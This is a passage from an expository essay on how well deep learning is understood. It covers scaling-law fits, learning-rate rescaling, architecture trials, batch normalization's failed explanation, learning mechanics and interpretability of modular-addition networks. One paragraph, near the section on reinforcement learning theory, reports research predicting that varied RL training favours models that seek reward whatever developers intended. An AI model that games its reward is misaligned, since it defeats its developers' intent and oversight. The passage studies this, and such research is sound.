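The usual procedure is still close to the one from 2022. Developers train a "ladder" of increasingly large networks, and a program searches for the constants that best fit the results, starting from a grid of initial guesses. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) show in *Ambiguous Fits* that very different constants can fit a ladder about equally well. For four published ladders, they looked for formulas that fitted at least as well as the standard result and used them to predict the loss at 300 times the largest computing budget in the data. The computing needed to reach a given loss was 14 to 146 times greater under the most pessimistic formula than under the most optimistic one.

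Some of that spread came from poor fitting, because the standard program had missed the best possible fit by between 2 and 180 per cent. But better fitting does not remove the problem, since on artificial data two formulas within 1 per cent of the best fit still differed by a factor of about 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend that developers calculate the range of predictions across all nearly optimal fits, and they provide an algorithm that does this with guaranteed bounds.

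*Skaling* (2026) changes the formula by combining features of the 2020 and 2022 versions. In one comparison, with the formulas fitted to a sparse selection of runs, the new formula reduced the error of the most distant predictions from 9.8 to 1.6. With the formulas fitted to the full set of runs, it reduced that error only slightly, from 2.5 to 2.3.

A textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), advises developers to keep some larger runs out of the fit and check the predictions against them. *Meta Models* (2026) describes such a check on Delphi, a set of 88 language models trained with one recipe. The researchers fitted 81 of them and predicted the loss of the other seven, the largest of which used 333 times as much computing as any model in the fit. The 2022 formula, refitted to these models, was wrong by 0.149 on average, a large error given that the original constants put Chinchilla's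 loss only about 0.06 below Gopher's. A forecast by Delphi's own developers was wrong by 0.018. The most accurate method, with an average error of 0.009, used a neural network to predict and correct the formula's errors. This method is a purely empirical design rule, because it gives developers a good forecast without explaining why the forecast holds.

### Where the formulas fail

The 2022 formula assumes that training goes through each text about once. Developers can repeat scarce text, but the network eventually overfits, meaning it starts to memorise the examples and does worse on new text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that earlier scaling laws for repeated text did not account for overfitting. It corrects the problem with stronger regularisation, meaning methods that discourage overfitting, and then compares training recipes by the loss at which each fitted curve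 levels off. This comparison is more useful than a tokens-per-weight rule to someone with plenty of computing power and little text.

A lower loss also has to improve performance on the tasks people care about. Forecasters often predict the loss from the computing budget, then use an S-shaped curve to predict accuracy on a task from the loss. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tested this method on the Delphi models. Once the researchers held out enough of the larger Delphi models, their predictions were poor because the loss forecast was wrong, even when they used stronger models to fit the curve.

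Performance on many tasks has no regular trend to fit. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that accuracy often rises and falls, jumps suddenly or shows no pattern as models grow, and that a task that scales predictably in one set-up may not in another. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that as few as 39 per cent of tasks scale reliably. It also cites more encouraging evidence that models with different architectures have similar abilities if they have the same loss and were trained on the same data.

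Reinforcement learning needs a different formula altogether. In this kind of training, which usually comes after training on text, the model attempts problems and the computer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that an S-shaped curve fitted the results more stably than a power law. If R is the share of problems the model solves after an amount of computing C,

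R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting level, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B is the steepness of the curve.

Most developers stop long before the ceiling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) therefore uses a simpler rule, in which each tenfold increase in computing adds the same amount to the score. An invented example shows how far this rule holds. Suppose a model starts at 30 per cent, its ceiling is 70 per cent, C_mid is 1,000 hours and B is 1. It solves 43 per cent of the problems after 500 hours and 50 per cent after 1,000. Adding the same 6.7 points for each further doubling correctly predicts 57 per cent at 2,000 hours. At 16,000 hours, it predicts 77 per cent, which is above the ceiling, while the model reaches 68. Consistent with this, predictions in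 *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) were very reliable in mathematics up to about twice the computing used for the fit, and less reliable in coding and planning.

### Whether theory gives the exponents

An engineer who could calculate α and β in advance would not need to train a series of models to find them. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, have done this for the exponent that applies when data is the limit. They measure how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens in the text weakens as the distance between them grows, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict with more preceding text. Their formula has no adjustable constants, and its predictions closely matched the results for two styles of Transformer on two collections of text, simple children's stories and Wikipedia articles.

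This is a considerable advance on 2020, although the theory covers only the data exponent and was tested only on small collections of text. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) instead derives neural scaling from known regularities in how often words occur, stating its assumptions at each step. It does not explain why language has the most important of these regularities, or give the numerical values of the exponents. Many other theories use simplified artificial data, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) questions how well such data represent real language.

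If Cagnetta and colleagues are right, β is largely a property of language. Like Carnot's theory of steam engines, their theory describes what limits a whole class of devices without assigning functions to the devices' parts.

### Rescaling the learning rate with width

Theory has given developers more direct help with the learning rate. A unit in a layer of width n adds up n products, one for each unit in the layer before. With Adam, a common optimizer, each training step moves every weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of its slope. The n small changes tend to push the unit's total in the same direction, so the total changes by about

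n × learning rate × typical size of an input

With a width of 256, a learning rate of 0.0032 and inputs of about 1, the total changes by about 0.8 in one step. With a width of 4,096 and the same learning rate, it changes by about 13, which can easily wreck training. The layer is 16 times wider, so the designer should divide the learning rate by 16, to 0.0002, which brings the change back to about 0.8.

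Maximal update parametrization is a set of rules of this kind for choosing the learning rates and random starting weights so that the changes in every layer stay about the same size at any width. The rules differ from layer to layer. Under Adam, weights in the first layer keep their original learning rate because widening the network does not add inputs to that layer. If a designer divided every learning rate by 16, the first layer would learn hardly anything.

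*Tensor Programs V* (2022) describes how to use this. The designer searches for good settings on a narrow network, then applies the rules when copying them to a wide one. In a translation experiment, the researchers tuned a network a quarter of the full width. The copied settings gave slightly better typical results than tuning the full-sized network on the same computing budget. Training broke down when they copied the settings without the rules.

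They also tuned a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights and a width of 4,096 by searching for good settings on a network with 40 million weights and a width of 256. The search took 7 per cent as much computation as training the large model, and the large model then outperformed the published GPT-3 of the same size. This comparison is less controlled, because the new model also used a different form of attention and more precise arithmetic.

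Theory gives the factor of 16, but somebody still has to find the 0.0032 by trial. Durand combined dimensional analysis with wind tunnel tests in the same way, and this is the closest thing machine learning has to his method. Knowing the theory behind the rule also lets a designer adapt it. With plain gradient descent, each step is proportional to the slope. Under these rules the slopes for the middle layers already shrink as the network widens, so the learning rate for those layers should stay the same instead of being divided by the width.

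The theory covers only width, so *Tensor Programs V* relies on experiments for copying settings between networks when depth, batch size or length of training changes. It reports that settings for regularization do not carry over. The best learning rate stops changing at a fairly modest width, while the loss keeps falling as the network gets wider. Nobody knows why the learning rate settles first, but if both settled at the same width, a network small enough to train with little compute would be no guide to a larger one.

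Developers can also predict good settings without this theory. *ArchSpace* (2026) measures how the loss depends on learning rate and batch size in smaller training runs and fits a formula to the results. For the largest model in each of its main series, the formula predicted the improvement from a bigger run to within 6 per cent.

### Choosing an architecture by trial

Developers have mostly improved the Transformer itself by trying changes and keeping those that work. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several new feed-forward layers. In the standard layer, the computer multiplies the input x by a table of weights W, replaces negative results with zero, and multiplies by a second table W₂. In the variant called SwiGLU, it also multiplies x by a third table V and uses one set of results to scale the other:

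standard: max(xW, 0) W₂

SwiGLU: (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂

Swish is a smooth function similar to the one that removes negative numbers, and ⊗ means multiplying the two lists number by number. A third table adds weights, so Shazeer reduced the width inside the layer from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the total number the same. The loss fell from 1.677 to 1.636. In shorter runs, repeats of the same design varied randomly by only about 0.01 or less, so the improvement was very probably real.

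Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed the success of these layers, "as all else, to divine benevolence". By 2024 SwiGLU was still the most widely used variant of its kind in recent large language models, according to *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024).

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, retested more than 40 published modifications in a single set-up and found that most gave no meaningful improvement. SwiGLU was an exception, lowering the loss from 1.838 to 1.789. This confirmation was not fully independent, because Shazeer co-authored both this study and the original SwiGLU study, and both built on the same software. The other successful changes were mostly minor, made the network larger or slower, or came from the software that Narang and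 colleagues used.

One possible explanation is that each modification needed its own settings. Narang and colleagues checked this for the Universal Transformer by trying 25 configurations. Only two beat the original attempt, and the best reached a loss of 2.265, worse than the ordinary Transformer's 2.182. They also asked the inventors of 12 modifications to check the code, and all six who replied said it was correct. Narang and colleagues concluded that many improvements probably depend on details of the software and tasks on which their inventors first tested them.

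Zhao, Lu and colleagues (*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, 2026) repeated the exercise on networks of 1.2 billion weights with 19 other modifications, nearly all newer. They trained the unmodified network three times to see how much its accuracy varied by chance, and only two modifications clearly beat it. One of these broke down in all three training runs at 3 billion weights, although a recipe tuned for it might have worked. The other, a small change to attention called Softpick, raised average accuracy on 12 tests by about 0.9 percentage points at 1.2 billion weights.

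They also found that the loss can be a poor guide to architecture. One modification to attention raised the loss by only 2.4 per cent but cut average accuracy by 16 points, even though every network had trained on the same text. This conflicts with the evidence in *Small-Scale Experiments* that models with the same training data and similar loss have similar abilities. That relation may hold for most architectures but fail for some changes to attention. Nobody knows which changes these are, so a developer who alters the attention layers has to test the new network on the tasks themselves, and again at a larger size.

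## Whether architectures and training methods have stated operational principles

Shazeer gave no reason for SwiGLU's success, but the designers of many other neural network parts explained what each part was for. People design architectures and training procedures, just as they design clocks, so the same four-part test applies. An account has to cover the parts, their functions, how those functions combine, and when the device will fail.

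### Gradient descent with backpropagation

This training procedure is meant to lower the loss on the training data. A forward pass runs a batch of examples through the network, stores every unit's output and calculates the loss. A backward pass, called backpropagation, then works from the last layer to the first and calculates the slope of the loss for every weight. The optimizer uses these slopes to adjust the weights.

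A computer could find the slopes without backpropagation by slightly changing one weight at a time, rerunning the network, and measuring the change in loss. For the digit reader, that would take 79,510 extra runs per update. The backward pass finds all the slopes with about twice the computation of one forward pass, because it reuses the results for later layers when it calculates the slopes for earlier ones.

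Reusing results in this way multiplies the slope by another factor at each layer, so the account implies that very deep networks will be hard to train. Over 20 layers, a factor of 0.5 at each layer shrinks the slope to about a millionth, so the early layers hardly learn, while a factor of 1.5 makes it grow more than 3,000 times.

A learning rate that is too high also makes training fail. Suppose the loss for a single weight w is ½kw², where k measures how sharply the loss curves. The slope is kw, so each step gives

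new w = (1 − learning rate × k) × w

With k = 10, a learning rate of 0.05 halves w at each step, bringing it closer to the best value, zero. A learning rate of 0.25 multiplies w by −1.5, so it overshoots zero by more each time. The account also rules out using the number of wrong answers as the loss, because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves that number the same, so the slope is zero and the weight isn't updated.

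This account passes the test if the purpose is to lower the training loss. It does not explain why a large network's loss gets so low, since gradient descent could in principle get stuck at a poor set of weights.

### Residual connections

In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that an image classifier with 56 layers made more errors than one with 20, even on its training images. In principle the deeper network could have copied the shallower one and used its other 36 layers to pass the result along unchanged. Gradient descent evidently had trouble finding weights that did this. Their solution was to let the input x of each block of layers bypass the block and add it to the block's output:

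y = x + F(x)

The bypass preserves what earlier layers have calculated, the block calculates a correction F(x), and the addition combines them. If no correction is needed, the block only has to output zero.

Many explanations of residual connections emphasise the backward pass. A residual block computes y = x + F(x), so the gradient of y with respect to x is 1 + F′(x), and a gradient can reach early layers through the bypass even when F′(x) is tiny. But He and colleagues doubted that vanishing gradients had made deep networks hard to train in the first place, because the gradients in their deep networks without residual connections were a healthy size. The parts of a residual block and their immediate effects are clear, but it is less certain which effect makes deep networks trainable.

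The formula also implies that a deep network can fail because its blocks' corrections add up to too large a total. If 100 blocks each add a correction of size 1, the total grows to about 10 when the corrections point in unrelated directions and to 100 when they all point the same way. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) explains that designers can prevent this by dividing each block's contribution by the depth or by its square root. Transformers converge to qualitatively different solutions under the two choices, and it is not yet clear which is more important to study.

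### Attention

An attention layer lets each position in a text collect information from other positions. From the numbers at each position, the layer calculates three lists: a query, a key and a value. The query represents what the position is looking for, the key what it can be matched on, and the value what it will pass on. To update one position, the layer multiplies its query q by each key k number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of the length d of the lists. It then converts these scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the values v:

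score for position j = (q · kⱼ)/√d

output = Σ weightⱼ × vⱼ, where weightⱼ = exp(scoreⱼ)/Σ exp(scoreᵢ)

These "weights" are recalculated for every text, unlike the weights set during training. For example, positions with scores of 3, 1 and 0 receive 84, 11 and 4 per cent of the total.

The division by √d also has a stated function. For two lists of 64 unrelated numbers of typical size 1, the sum of their products is typically about 8 in size. The Google researchers who introduced the Transformer suspected that large scores would make training difficult. With scores of 30, 10 and 0, the first position gets practically all of the total, and a small change in any score makes almost no difference, so the slopes nearly vanish. Dividing by 8, the square root of 64, keeps the scores small enough to prevent this.

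Other limits also follow directly from the formula. It doesn't depend on word order, so if every position can attend to every other, "dog" gets the same output in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". Designers therefore add information about position separately. Comparing every position with every other takes a million comparisons for 1,000 tokens and 100 million for 10,000. Because the shares must add up to one, a position has to collect something even when nothing in the text is relevant. Softpick, the small change to attention that did well in Zhao and colleagues' tests, removes that requirement.

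Attention has a stated operational principle as a way of moving information between positions. What a particular query matches depends on the trained weights, so researchers have to discover it after training.

### Batch normalization

An account can pass all four parts of the test and still be false, as happened with batch normalization. This method adds a layer that adjusts each unit's outputs over a batch of training examples. If y is one of these outputs, and μ and σ are their mean and standard deviation over the batch, the layer calculates

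z = γ × (y − μ)/σ + β

Training determines γ and β. With γ = 1 and β = 0, outputs of 2, 4, 6 and 8 become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

*Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) explains the method as a way to reduce "internal covariate shift", the change in a layer's inputs as training updates the layers before it. Later layers have to keep adjusting to this change. Keeping the mean and spread of their inputs steady should reduce the adjustment needed. In the paper's tests, a leading image classifier with batch normalization reached the same accuracy as the original in one-fourteenth as many training steps.

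The explanation names the parts, gives their functions and connects them to faster training. It also implies that the benefit should disappear if something makes the inputs unsteady again.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested that in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* They trained three versions of an image classifier: an ordinary network, one with batch normalization, and one with batch normalization and random noise added after each normalization. The noise shifted and stretched each unit's outputs by amounts that changed at every step, which made the inputs to later layers less steady than in the ordinary network. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the normalized one, and both did much better than the ordinary one. The same noise stopped the ordinary network from training at all.

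Random noise may differ from the gradual shifts that training causes, so Santurkar and colleagues also measured those shifts. For each layer, they compared the slopes before and after an update to the earlier layers. If batch normalization spared later layers from adapting, their slopes should have changed less than in ordinary networks, but they changed about as much or more. In a simplified 25-layer network, the slopes barely changed without normalization, while with it the slopes before and after the update were almost unrelated. The normalized networks still trained much better than the ordinary ones.

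Their own explanation was that batch normalization makes the loss smoother, so that a slope stays accurate over a longer step. In the example with a single weight, this means a smaller k, which allows a higher learning rate. They measured how much the slope changed as they moved along its direction. Early in training, this change differed nearly a hundredfold between networks with and without batch normalization. They also tested variants that divide the outputs by other measures of their size. These made the inputs to later layers less steady than in an ordinary network, but they smoothed the loss and trained about as well as batch normalization.

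Santurkar and colleagues supported this with a proof that normalizing a single layer limits the slopes with respect to that layer's outputs to γ/σ times their original size. If σ is 4 and γ is 1, the slopes shrink to a quarter or less. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) presents a similar result and notes that the reduction is considerable only in some cases, such as when γ is smaller than σ. Santurkar and colleagues' experiments also did not include a layer that normalizes without smoothing, which would have been the most direct test of whether smoothing causes the benefit.

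Other researchers proposed different explanations. If every weight leading into a normalized unit doubles, y, μ and σ all double and z stays the same, so only the relative sizes of these weights matter, and γ sets the overall scale. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) attributes faster training to this separation of relative size from scale. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes a later explanation for networks with residual connections: batch normalization makes most blocks contribute little at first, so the network trains as if it were shallow. Both are compatible with the smoothing explanation, and each of the three may be right for some networks.

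Engineers adopted batch normalization because it worked, and it worked just as well after its original explanation failed. Their empirical design rule was to add these layers and try a higher learning rate. They also understood the layer's arithmetic, so they could predict some failures. In a batch of one, for example, a unit's value y equals the batch mean μ, so the unit outputs its learned offset β whatever its input. To handle single images after training, the network uses averages of μ and the standard deviation σ collected during training.

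They lacked a correct account of how normalizing the outputs speeds up training. This mattered most to anyone who wanted to improve the method. A designer who believed the original explanation would have looked for ways to make the inputs steadier, and would have had no reason to try the variants that worked despite making the inputs less steady.

### The alchemy dispute

Batch normalization was one of Ali Rahimi's examples when he called machine learning "alchemy" in December 2017. Rahimi, a researcher at Google, was accepting an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for a paper he and Ben Recht had written ten years earlier. He complained that the field increasingly relied on tricks that worked well but were poorly understood. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a cryptography teacher's blog post about the dispute, describes cryptography as similar to alchemy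 until Claude Shannon put it on a mathematical basis.

In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued that useful devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them, and gave the telescope, the steam engine and the aeroplane as examples. He wrote that Rahimi's complaint was like "criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot". He also thought such criticism was dangerous. Researchers had neglected neural networks for more than ten years, he argued, partly because nobody could prove that training would converge, and had preferred methods that came with proofs but often worked less well.

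LeCun was right about the order of events and the harm done by insisting on proofs, but his comparison with Watt doesn't answer Rahimi's complaint. Watt lacked a theory of heat, but he knew what the separate condenser was for and why it saved coal. In 2017, users of batch normalization had no comparable knowledge of how it sped up training. They were more like the Consolidated engineers, who had good test results for the Davis wing but a mistaken theory of why it worked. LeCun's comparison fits backpropagation and attention better, because people could explain how those worked before they had a theory of deep learning.

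Rahimi had not asked mainly for theory either. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he wrote that the problem was one of teaching and that "math for math's sake" would not help. Newcomers were confused, he said, because experienced researchers did not explain their methods in terms of small, simple parts. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), he and Recht asked for controlled experiments like those of physicists and called "because it worked" a "justification of last resort". Rahimi and several colleagues later suggested removing the parts of an algorithm one at a time and checking whether it still works, according to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*. These are ways of finding an operational principle. The noise experiment on batch normalization, which appeared five months after the speech, was the kind of work Rahimi wanted.

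One of the speech's examples shows how useful such knowledge is. Rahimi described a training run that broke down after a small change in how the software rounded numbers. A colleague then found that the change had rounded β₂, a setting of the Adam optimizer, from 0.999 to 1. Adam keeps a running average of the squared slopes, and β₂ is the share of the old average that it retains at each step. At 1, the average never takes in new slopes and stays at its starting value of zero. Adam corrects for that starting value by dividing the average by 1 − β₂ᵗ, where t is the number of steps, so here it divides zero by zero. Someone who knows what β₂ does can predict the breakdown without running the program. The addendum acknowledges that this was an ordinary software bug, but describes two other cases in which adding numbers in a different order led training to very different solutions.

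### Why training works on new data

People train networks to handle examples outside the training data, but the account of gradient descent covers only the training loss. A program that memorized all its training images could have zero training loss and still be useless on new ones.

Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed how large this gap was in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017). They trained networks on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, then replaced the correct labels with random ones and trained again. One network's outputs matched every training label in both cases. On new images, it was right about 86 per cent of the time after training on the correct labels and about 10 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, after training on the random ones.

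The architecture and training procedure were the same both times, so any explanation of the difference has to involve the data as well. The result also undermined the usual theoretical guarantees, which rely on a model being unable to fit most random labels, so that success on the training data is evidence of a real pattern. They provide almost no information about a network that can fit any labels.

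*An Addendum to Alchemy* points out that people adjust their architectures until gradient descent works well on them, so an optimizer that lowers the training loss faster can do worse on new data. On this view, gradient descent finds solutions that generalize because people kept the architectures that suited it, not because it has a special ability to find them. If so, years of trial and error by designers partly explain good performance on new data.

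### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of training is emerging and propose calling it "learning mechanics". They accept that practitioners still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory has little role in daily practice. They see complexity as the main obstacle, because researchers already know the exact equations of training and can record every weight at every step. They want to predict overall quantities, such as the loss, without following each part, as physicists do with gases. They call learning mechanics the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability its biology.

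Some simplified networks are already fully solvable. In a deep linear network, units add up their inputs but do not apply the function f. The smallest example has two weights, a and b, one after the other, so its output is abx. Suppose the correct output is sx, where s is the strength of a pattern in the data. If a and b start out equal and u is their product, gradient descent with very small steps gives

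rate of change of u = 2u(s − u)

When u starts small, it grows slowly, then quickly, and levels off at s. Under suitable starting conditions, a larger network of this kind learns each pattern in its data separately according to this equation. Suppose one pattern has strength 3, another has strength 1, and u starts at 0.001 for both. After 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, the network has learned about 98 per cent of the stronger pattern and 5 per cent of the weaker one.

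This could help explain why networks do well on new data. If real regularities are strong and accidental ones are weak, a network will learn the real ones first. Ordinary networks also often learn simpler functions first, but the equation does not apply to them exactly.

Another simplification assumes that training hardly changes the weights, so that the network's output changes in proportion to the changes in the weights. Researchers can then predict the network's accuracy on new data from its architecture and the structure of the data. But real networks often need fewer examples than this theory predicts, because their units learn to respond to useful features of the data.

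Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which the scale of a network's output determines whether training organizes its units into groups. A "student" network with 200 units learned to match the outputs of a "teacher" network with three. When the researchers multiplied the student's output by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the directions of the teacher's three units. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss still fell, but the weights hardly moved and did not form these groups.

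Learning mechanics is scientific theory because it describes how training behaves, not what each part of a trained network does. But designers can derive rules from it, as they do when rescaling the learning rate with network width. The student experiment also suggests that theory may eventually indicate which training recipes produce networks with distinct parts for interpretability researchers to find.

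### Theories of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has some regularities that developers can use without knowing why they hold. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Yuchen, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined how this training changes a model's tables of weights. They approximated the changes to each table by multiplying one column of numbers by one row, which reduces the nearly 17 million entries of a 4,096 by 4,096 table to 8,192 numbers. The best approximation of this kind recovered over 99 per cent of the improvement in reasoning. They also extrapolated the final changes from an early part of training, which made training up to 2.5 times faster while keeping more than 96 per cent of the reasoning performance. They tested the pattern on 13 language models and 10 training algorithms, and these tests are the reason for developers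 to trust it as an empirical design rule.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) instead derives a prediction from a mathematical theory. Regret is how far a system's reward falls short of the best possible. The theory counts a solution as simpler if a larger region of nearby weights performs almost as well. It predicts that training will move from simple solutions with high regret to complex ones with low regret. In an experiment with an agent moving around a grid, regret fell in sudden steps as complexity rose. This is a very limited test, and the theory does not identify what an agent has learned at each step.

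Developers of language models also want to know whether training will make particular kinds of behaviour more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper reports that experiments with several training set-ups supported the framework. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what will earn reward and doing that, whatever the developers intended.

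Suppose, for example, that a model makes 1,000 attempts at a single task. A trick that works only on that task and a general habit of seeking reward can both earn reward on every attempt. If the 1,000 attempts are instead spread evenly over 100 tasks, the trick can help on only 10 attempts, while the general habit can still help on all 1,000. *Physics of RL* reached a similar hypothesis from a simpler model, in which reward-seeking that is very rare at the start can dominate by the end of training if the tasks are varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more varied the tasks must be, and the relation is close to a power law.

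Trait Selection Decomposition is a theory of training in the same way that population genetics is a theory of inheritance. A biologist can predict that a trait will spread without knowing how the organ responsible for it works. Similarly, a developer could use the framework to predict that reward-seeking will become more common, but would still have to examine the trained network to find out which parts produce it.

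## Operational principles recovered from small trained networks

Researchers have worked out what the parts of some small trained networks do. The networks they have studied most thoroughly add whole numbers modulo a fixed number, which means dividing the sum by that number and keeping the remainder. For example, 100 + 50 is 37 modulo 113, because dividing 150 by 113 leaves a remainder of 37.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a Transformer with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer of 512 units on this task. Each of the 113 numbers was a separate symbol, so the inputs contained no information about order or size. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs as training data. The network soon memorised these pairs but needed about 10,000 passes through them to answer nearly all the others correctly,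 which is an example of grokking.

### How the network adds

An ordinary clock face adds modulo 12. Ten o'clock is 300 degrees round from the top, three hours are another 90 degrees, and the total of 390 degrees is a full turn plus 30 degrees, which is one o'clock. The network does something similar on circles with 113 places. On each circle the number a is at the angle wa, where

w = 360° × k/113

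and k, the frequency, is a whole number. With k = 1, consecutive numbers are next to each other. With k = 14, each number is 14 places further round than the one before. According to Nanda and colleagues, the calculation has four steps:

1. The embedding, a table of weights that turns each symbol into a list of numbers, supplies the cosine and sine of wa and wb for a few frequencies.
2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine these into the cosine and sine of w(a + b).
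3. The output weights compare the result with every possible answer c, giving each a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for any other.
4. The network adds up the scores from all its frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

The second step relies on two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

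A sum modulo 7 is small enough to do by hand. The answer to 5 + 4 is 2. With k = 1, each place is 51.4 degrees. So 5 is at 257.1 degrees, with a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of −0.97, and 4 is at 205.7 degrees, with a cosine of −0.90 and a sine of −0.43. The identities give

cosine of the sum = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22

sine of the sum = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

These belong to an angle of 102.9 degrees, which is where 2 is. The possible answers then score as follows at each of the three frequencies available:

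| Answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

At any single frequency, two wrong answers score fairly close to the right one. Those two answers are different at each frequency, so adding the scores across frequencies leaves a wide gap between the right answer and all the wrong ones.

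The network trained on 113 numbers mainly used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It needed more than one because a single frequency can score a wrong answer almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer, because 8 × 14 is 112, one place short of a full circle. If all five frequencies count equally, the same wrong answer scores 1.4, against 5 for the right one.

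### Evidence that the network works this way

Nanda and colleagues first found sine and cosine waves in the network's weights. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong in the embedding, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of those. The weights from the feed-forward layer to the answers consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines at the same five frequencies.

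They then looked for the trigonometric identities in the activations, the numbers that the units produce for a given input. For the cosine at frequency 14, they found

44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb)

The identity requires the two coefficients to be equal, and they nearly are. The other frequencies gave similar results.

The ablations are the most important evidence, because a regular pattern could still be a by-product that contributes nothing to the answer. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the loss much worse, while removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent. Nanda and colleagues also replaced the outputs of 433 of the 512 units with simple formulas, each using sines and cosines of one frequency, and accuracy did not change. These experiments tested a specific calculation in a network that did only one job, unlike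 the ablations on the simulated microprocessor.

Snapshots from training gave further support. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the network relied increasingly on the five frequencies, but its performance on new pairs hardly changed. That performance improved only after weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, had removed much of what the network had memorised.

It is not obvious how the units in the feed-forward layer, which replace negative totals with zero, could produce the cosine of a sum. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out that Nanda and colleagues had described this layer's inputs and outputs, but not how it turns one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues explain this step for a slightly different network, which seemed to add in another way.

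### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. Some networks had ordinary attention, and others had attention fixed at a constant value, so it could only average the two inputs. The researchers called the procedure described above the "clock" and concluded that the networks with fixed attention used a different one, which they called the "pizza".

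The pizza procedure also begins by placing the two numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. On an ordinary clock face, the point halfway between 10 and 3 lies inside the circle, in the direction of 15 degrees. Doubling this gives 30 degrees, or one o'clock, which is the right answer. The score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor at the front is the distance of the halfway point from the centre. When that distance is zero, the halfway point can't be used to determine the sum. For example, on a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their halfway point at the centre, but their sums are 8 and 10.

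Zhong and colleagues checked this by keeping only one of the circles in a fixed-attention network. Its accuracy fell to zero for pairs with certain differences, as the formula implies, and to 32.8 per cent overall. With three circles, its overall accuracy was 91.4 per cent. A network with ordinary attention did not fail in this pattern and scored 100 per cent with three circles.

Using several circles helps because two numbers that are opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The fixed-attention network's main circles had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 26, the midpoint between their positions is only 0.03 from the centre of the first circle, but 0.53 and 0.34 from the centres of the other two.

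Yip and colleagues explained how a feed-forward layer can double the angle. Each unit in a group has its own offset φ, and the offsets are spread fairly evenly round the circle. A unit's output is a wave with its negative half cut off, and the output weights multiply it by another wave with twice the offset. Adding up the units resembles finding the area under a curve by adding thin rectangles, and that area is

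∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

Adding the units' contributions produces the right-hand side, because the unwanted parts cancel. No single unit calculates it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same doubled offsets and even spacing in simpler networks with no attention, and compares the cancellation to a majority vote.

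### One operational principle or two

The pure clock and the pure pizza combine the angles differently and fail differently. The aeroplane and the helicopter were treated as having separate operational principles for the same kinds of reasons. But later studies found that the trained networks differ much less than the two formulas do.

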